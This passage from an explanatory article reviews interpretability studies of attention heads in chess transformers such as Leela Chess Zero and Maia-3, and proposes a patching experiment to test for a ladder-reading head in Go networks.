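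No one appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2026 transformers on ring positions. A good result against the original attacker would be hard to interpret, because KataGo's training games have included ring positions since 2022. A fairer test would compare a transformer with a convolutional network trained on the same games, and train a new attacker against each. The attacker needs only the network's outputs, not its weights, but training the one for FAR.AI's transformer took 409 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre graphics card, even though it started from the original attacker.

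## Testing attention heads by intervention: the evidence from chess and a test for Go

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes or patches a single attention head in a Go network. The closest evidence comes from chess. Several strong chess transformers keep one token for each of the 64 squares, as a Go transformer can for each point. Researchers can therefore block the information that a head moves between two squares and check whether the network still finds the right move. The best-studied of these networks belongs to Leela Chess Zero, which, like AlphaGo Zero, trains its policy to match the results of a search.

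### One attention weight among 1.5 million

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether Leela's policy network, run without search, uses information about its own future moves when it chooses the current one. The network has 15 layers of 24 attention heads, 360 in total.

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, h4 is where the third move lands. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

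The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a much smaller network does not. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted board by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They chose changes that spoiled the best move for Leela but had little effect on the smaller network's output. This excluded obvious changes, such as a new pawn that attacks the square where the knight lands.

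They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced its values at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted board. They measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, the same scale that Zhou and colleagues used for White's winning chances. In layer 10, replacing the values at the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the squares of the first move, the third move and the corruption, the largest effect from any one square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

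In later layers, the first move's square becomes the most important, so some part of the network must move the information there. When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights moved information from the third move's square to the first move's square.

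Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. This weight is one of about 1.5 million attention weights that the network computes for each position.

But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, and it depended on the kind of puzzle. In 83 percent of them, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece there. In the rest, removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the single one. L12H12 therefore matters for certain combinations, not for look-ahead in general.

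Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the legal moves of one kind of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the example, they blocked information from h4 in the rook heads. They left the connection to the rook's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself.

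This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect, so the drop depends on both which heads are blocked and which square.

### Different heads for different combinations

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In pattern 112, for example, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one. Cruz then patched every head for each pattern.

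| Pattern of landing squares | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|
| 111 | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 112 | L12H12 |
| 122 | None |
| 123 | None |

Even for pattern 112, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by only 0.73 on average. The network must find the moves in the last two patterns another way, perhaps with many heads that each contribute a little.

In longer puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the square of the fifth move to that of the first. Another head, L12H17, has a similar role in some longer combinations. L12H12 matters more when the combination ends in checkmate, and L12H17 when it does not. Even for the seventh move, a probe found the square more often in the trained network than in an untrained one, but its accuracy was low.

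Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network assigned roughly equal probability to two different continuations. Damaging the information about the third move of one continuation often made the network favour the first move of the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one line of play, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

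The blog post *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* (2024) argues that all of Jenner and colleagues' evidence also fits a network that has memorised patterns spanning several moves. Such a network could learn that a knight move to g6 often works when the enemy king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more examples, it could learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the checkmate. It would also need information about h4, so removing that information would do the same damage as in a network that looks ahead.

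The critic tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with one winning move. Composed problems differ from ordinary games, so memorised patterns should help less. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. If it had found the checkmates, its value output should also have shown a high chance of winning, but the average was about 40 percent in the mating problems it solved, however many moves the mate took, and about 30 percent in those it did not. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas a network that calculated would be expected to solve shorter ones more often.

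Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that the network often finds the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural. The paper avoids this by excluding puzzles that a weak network can solve. The critic concedes that the results also fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead. Jenner places Leela on a spectrum between a table of memorised positions and pure search, far from both ends. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern recognition.

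The interventions show that information from a future square influences the current move, but not how the network computed that information. Generalisation is a better test of that. For Go, a researcher could train a network without any games that contain ladders longer than 20 moves, then test it on longer ladders. The network should succeed if it learned a general method and fail if it memorised patterns. Leela Zero's trouble with ladders of unusual length suggests that its method is closer to pattern recognition.

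### Solutions that the network discards

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at the same network's failures. They used the logit lens, which reads a policy from an intermediate layer, and collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move was the top choice partway through the network but not at the end.

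L12H12 works much as usual in these puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in this head again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of them. In 61.6 percent, doing so had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The network represents the winning continuation but plays something else, usually a quiet move instead of a sacrifice or another forcing move.

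Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They shifted the values in layer 13 in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The shift also made the network fail some puzzles it had solved before, but on a general set of 10,000 puzzles the share solved still rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. The training objective does not explain the failures, because the search that supplies the training targets would put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move.

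A head in a Go network could therefore carry correct information about a ladder even if that information doesn't affect the final policy. Measuring only the final policy would miss such a head, so it would be worth measuring the effect on intermediate policies too.

### Position encodings that change with the board

Part of what a chess head attends to comes from its position encoding. *Chessformer* describes one called Geometric Attention Bias, which adapts to the position. The network first compresses the whole board into a short vector, x. From this it computes a set of mixing weights c for each head and uses them to combine templates that all layers share. Each template T is a 64 × 64 table with one number for every pair of squares. The bias for head h is

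Bₕ(x) = Σ cₕₖ(x) Tₖ,

where k numbers the templates. The head adds this bias to its ordinary query-key scores before the softmax. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that Leela's code calls the same module smolgen. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied also uses smolgen, so their attention weights combine both components.

To find out what each of the two components contributes, *Chessformer* measured the correlations between rows of scores on 30,000 positions. Each row contains one square's scores for all 64 squares.

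| Rows compared | Geometric bias | Query-key scores |
|---|---|---|
| The same square in different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares in the same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias depends mostly on where the query square is, while the query-key scores are high for much the same squares whichever square is the query. In one example, the query-key scores are high for important pieces, the bias is high for squares a rook's move away, and their sum makes a white rook's square attend to a black knight's. The constructed diagonal head for Go worked the same way, with one term for points on the line and another for white stones.

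However, the bias can change during a game. In L14H11, a head in a large Leela network, it covers many kinds of piece movement early on and mainly king moves late in the game. An ablation result from the middle game may therefore not apply to the endgame.

A small network with this encoding was 83 Elo points stronger than one of the same size with an absolute encoding. The encoding's designers caution that it is specialised to chess and that other domains would need their own symmetries and tokens. On a full-size Go board, each template would need 130,321 numbers instead of 4,096.

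### From one fork head to several

The clearest case of a single head that seemed responsible for a tactic comes from Maia-3, a family of Chessformer models that predict human moves at a chosen skill level. *Fork around and find out part 2* (Litman, 2026) studied knight forks of the king and queen in the smallest model, which has 5 million parameters. In these forks, the king has to escape, so the knight can capture the queen next.

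With the logit lens, Litman found that a move's score jumped right after the attention step in layer 5 for 92 percent of the forking moves but only 18 percent of the second-best moves. Litman then removed each head in that layer on 100 boards. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's score before the softmax by 2.94 on average, which divides its odds against a move with an unchanged score by about 19. Removing any other head in the layer changed the score by at most 0.14. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the top move on 62 of the 100 boards, compared with at most 11 when any other head was removed. In a later summary, Litman gives the average drop in score as 2.78.

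Every test position involved a knight move, so the ablation showed that head 5 was important but not that it specifically detected forks. When a pawn forked the same two pieces, the network did not depend on head 5, but it did depend on it for ordinary strong knight moves. As described earlier, the head grades knight moves in general.

In a larger model, the work is also less concentrated. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of the 128 heads of a 23-million-parameter Maia-3 model at 19 skill settings from 700 to 2500 Elo, and three heads stood out. The skill setting is an input, so the network's weights stayed the same.

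| Head | Contribution to forks as the skill setting rises |
|---|---|
| L2H8 | Roughly constant, between 0.5 and 0.75, for forks by every kind of piece tested |
| L5H2 and L7H12 | Grow four to eight times for knight forks, to 30 percent of the effects of all heads at 2500 |

Litman suggests that L2H8 computes something generally useful, such as the location of pieces worth attacking, and that the deeper heads add more specialised calculations. To summarise the shift, Litman averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by the total effect of its heads:

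average depth = Σ ℓ mₗ / Σ mₗ,

where ℓ is the layer and mₗ is the sum of the absolute changes in the move's score when each of its heads is removed. Between skill settings of 700 and 2500, this average rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by just over half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

Part of the shift is unrelated to forks, because moves that simply lose a piece also shifted 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper. These moves became less likely as the skill setting rose, so greater confidence in a move cannot explain the whole shift.

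Which head handles forks thus depends on the model's size, the skill setting and the piece that makes the fork. Likewise, a claim that a particular head handles ladders in Go would apply only to the network and the kinds of ladder tested.

### What carries over to Go

The experimental method carries over almost unchanged, and reading the result may even be simpler in Go. A chess move's score depends on the tokens of two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands, while a Go move is a single point. (A Go network's policy head could still combine information from many points, although Leela Zero's hardly does.)

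The findings about particular heads carry over less well to Go. A bishop's possible moves depend on its square and on the pieces in its way, so a head with a fixed pattern of attention can capture most of them. Go stones never move, and the relations that matter depend on connected stones and empty points. Two stones ten lines apart may belong to the same group and share all its liberties, or they may be unrelated, and a single stone between them can make the difference. No fixed set of offsets can represent "connected to this stone", so a head would have to use information about the groups that earlier layers had collected.

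Unlike most Go tactics, ladders follow a nearly fixed path once they start, so a head that follows a diagonal, like Leela's bishop heads, could find a ladder breaker. This makes ladders the best place to look for a similar mechanism in Go, but finding one would be little evidence of how heads handle life and death or rings.

Sudoku-like grid puzzles are another parallel, since their symbols, like Go stones, don't move once placed. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes heads that each collect the digits already placed in one region and lower the scores of those digits elsewhere in it. When the researchers replaced the output of a head for rows 7 to 9 with its average, the suppressed scores rose by 1.69, while the control scores fell by 0.22. Heads can therefore specialise in lines on a static board. But the puzzle's rules define its lines, whereas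 a Go network has to learn from the stones which lines matter.

A ladder may also take dozens of moves, while the chess network's information about future moves is already weak by the seventh. Leela Zero seems to use a shortcut instead of reading the ladder out move by move, and a Go transformer may do the same, so it is unclear which point would correspond to the third move's square in chess. The obvious candidate is the ladder breaker's point. Another candidate, in the corner ladder described earlier, is B3, where the fleeing group connects to the breaker on B2.

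### A proposed test for a ladder head

The experiment proposed below uses suggested sample sizes and thresholds. The 19x19 ResTNet is a good first subject because it has only twelve heads. One of them, head 3 of the second transformer block, is a candidate because its published attention map highlights a distant stone that a fleeing group can reach. The experimenter could then test KataGo's transformers, provided any ladder input stays unchanged.

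The test needs sets of boards that differ as little as possible. In the corner ladder, for example, White's stone on D4 is under attack, and Black considers starting it with D3.

| Board | Change | Does the ladder work? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | Yes |
| Breaker | White stone added on B2 | No |
| Off the path | White stone added on D1 | Yes |
| No ladder | White stone added on B2, black stone on E4 moved far away | There is none |

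The real test should use longer ladders on ordinary middle-game boards, with the breaker 7 to 14 lines from the ladder move. At shorter distances, the six convolutions before ResTNet's first transformer block could already have carried information about the breaker to the ladder move. A program should play out every ladder to confirm the table's last column. About 200 sets would be enough to start with, each in all eight orientations and with both colours as the attacker.

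Earlier positions in the input could cause trouble, because a newly added stone would be missing from them. Jenner and colleagues had a similar problem with Leela and retrained the network slightly so that it no longer needed past positions. A simpler solution for Go would be to add the stone to every earlier position too, if its point was empty in all of them.

The experimenter should first check that the policy distinguishes the clear boards from those with a breaker, as Leela Zero's does. If it does not, the policy contains no ladder reading to explain. The experimenter should then patch the outputs of all twelve heads together from the breaker board into the clear one. ResTNet's seven residual blocks contain 14 convolutions, enough to carry information about most breakers without attention. If patching all the heads hardly changes the probability of the ladder move, the convolutions are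 carrying that information and the network has no ladder head.

Otherwise, the experimenter would patch each head separately, in both directions, and measure the effect on the same percentage scale as Du's channel patches. With 200 ladders, eight orientations, two colours, twelve heads and two directions, this requires 76,800 evaluations, which would take little more than an hour even at 50 milliseconds each. To avoid selecting a head by chance, the experimenter should choose the head using half of the ladders and measure its effect on the other half, keeping all versions of a ladder in the same half.

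The last intervention removes only the information that the chosen head moves from the breaker to the ladder move. On the breaker board, the experimenter subtracts the breaker's contribution from the head's output at the ladder move. This contribution is the product Aᵢⱼ W vⱼ from the discussion of attention maps, where i is the point of the ladder move, j is the breaker's point, and vⱼ includes any offset vector that the encoding adds. If the network relies on this connection, it should behave as if the breaker were absent, and the probability of the ladder move should rise. This prediction is stricter than the one in chess, where damage to the network lowered the probability of a correct move, because here the damage has to raise the probability of one particular bad move.

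General damage could still have that effect if the network starts ladders by default, so the test needs controls. One control is to remove connections from other white stones with similar attention weights, and another is to remove connections from the breaker in other heads. ResTNet is small enough to test all eleven other heads, while a random sample would do for a larger network. On the board with the stone just off the path, removing the connection from that stone should also change little, as should patching the head's output from that board into the clear one.

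A negative result for the single connection would not be conclusive in ResTNet, because tokens up to six lines from the breaker may already contain information about it. Away from the edge, those tokens cover a 13 × 13 square, almost half the board. The experimenter should therefore also block larger areas around the breaker, such as 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 points, and compare the effects with those of blocking areas of the same size elsewhere. The experimenter should also separately test the point where the fleeing group would meet the breaker.

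Since rotating the board can swap the heads' roles, the results should list each of the four ladder directions separately. The two orientations that share a direction should depend on the same head.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| One head has a large effect in both patching directions, most of it comes from the breaker's connection, and the controls change little | Supports a ladder head |
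| The same, but only for one ladder direction | Supports a head for that direction, with others to find for the rest |
| One head has a large effect, but only blocking a wider area removes it | The head carries ladder information that earlier layers have spread around the breaker |
| The stone off the path has nearly the same effect as the breaker | The head reports nearby white stones, not whether the ladder works |
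| No head matters much alone, but all of them matter together | Several heads share the work, or others compensate when one changes |
| All heads together have little effect | Refutes a ladder head in this network |

The test could require the chosen head to have an effect of at least 50 percent on the second half of the ladders, with at least half of that effect coming from the breaker's connection. If no head's effect exceeded 10 percent in any direction, that would be evidence against a ladder head. The exact thresholds are arbitrary, but the experimenter should fix them before seeing the results. If the effect is spread across several heads, the next step could be the method in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which splits a chess network's attention layers into finer features.

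Even a head that passes these tests may not be specific to ladders, as the supposed fork head showed. If the head still moves the same information from the breaker to D3 on the boards without a ladder, it is only a breaker indicator, like Leela Zero's channel 118. The experimenter should also remove the head in positions where a distant stone on a diagonal matters for another reason, and in positions where Black captures stones with a net, a loose enclosure that needs no chase. A head that matters in the first kind of position but not the second would be a diagonal head that the network happens to use for ladders.
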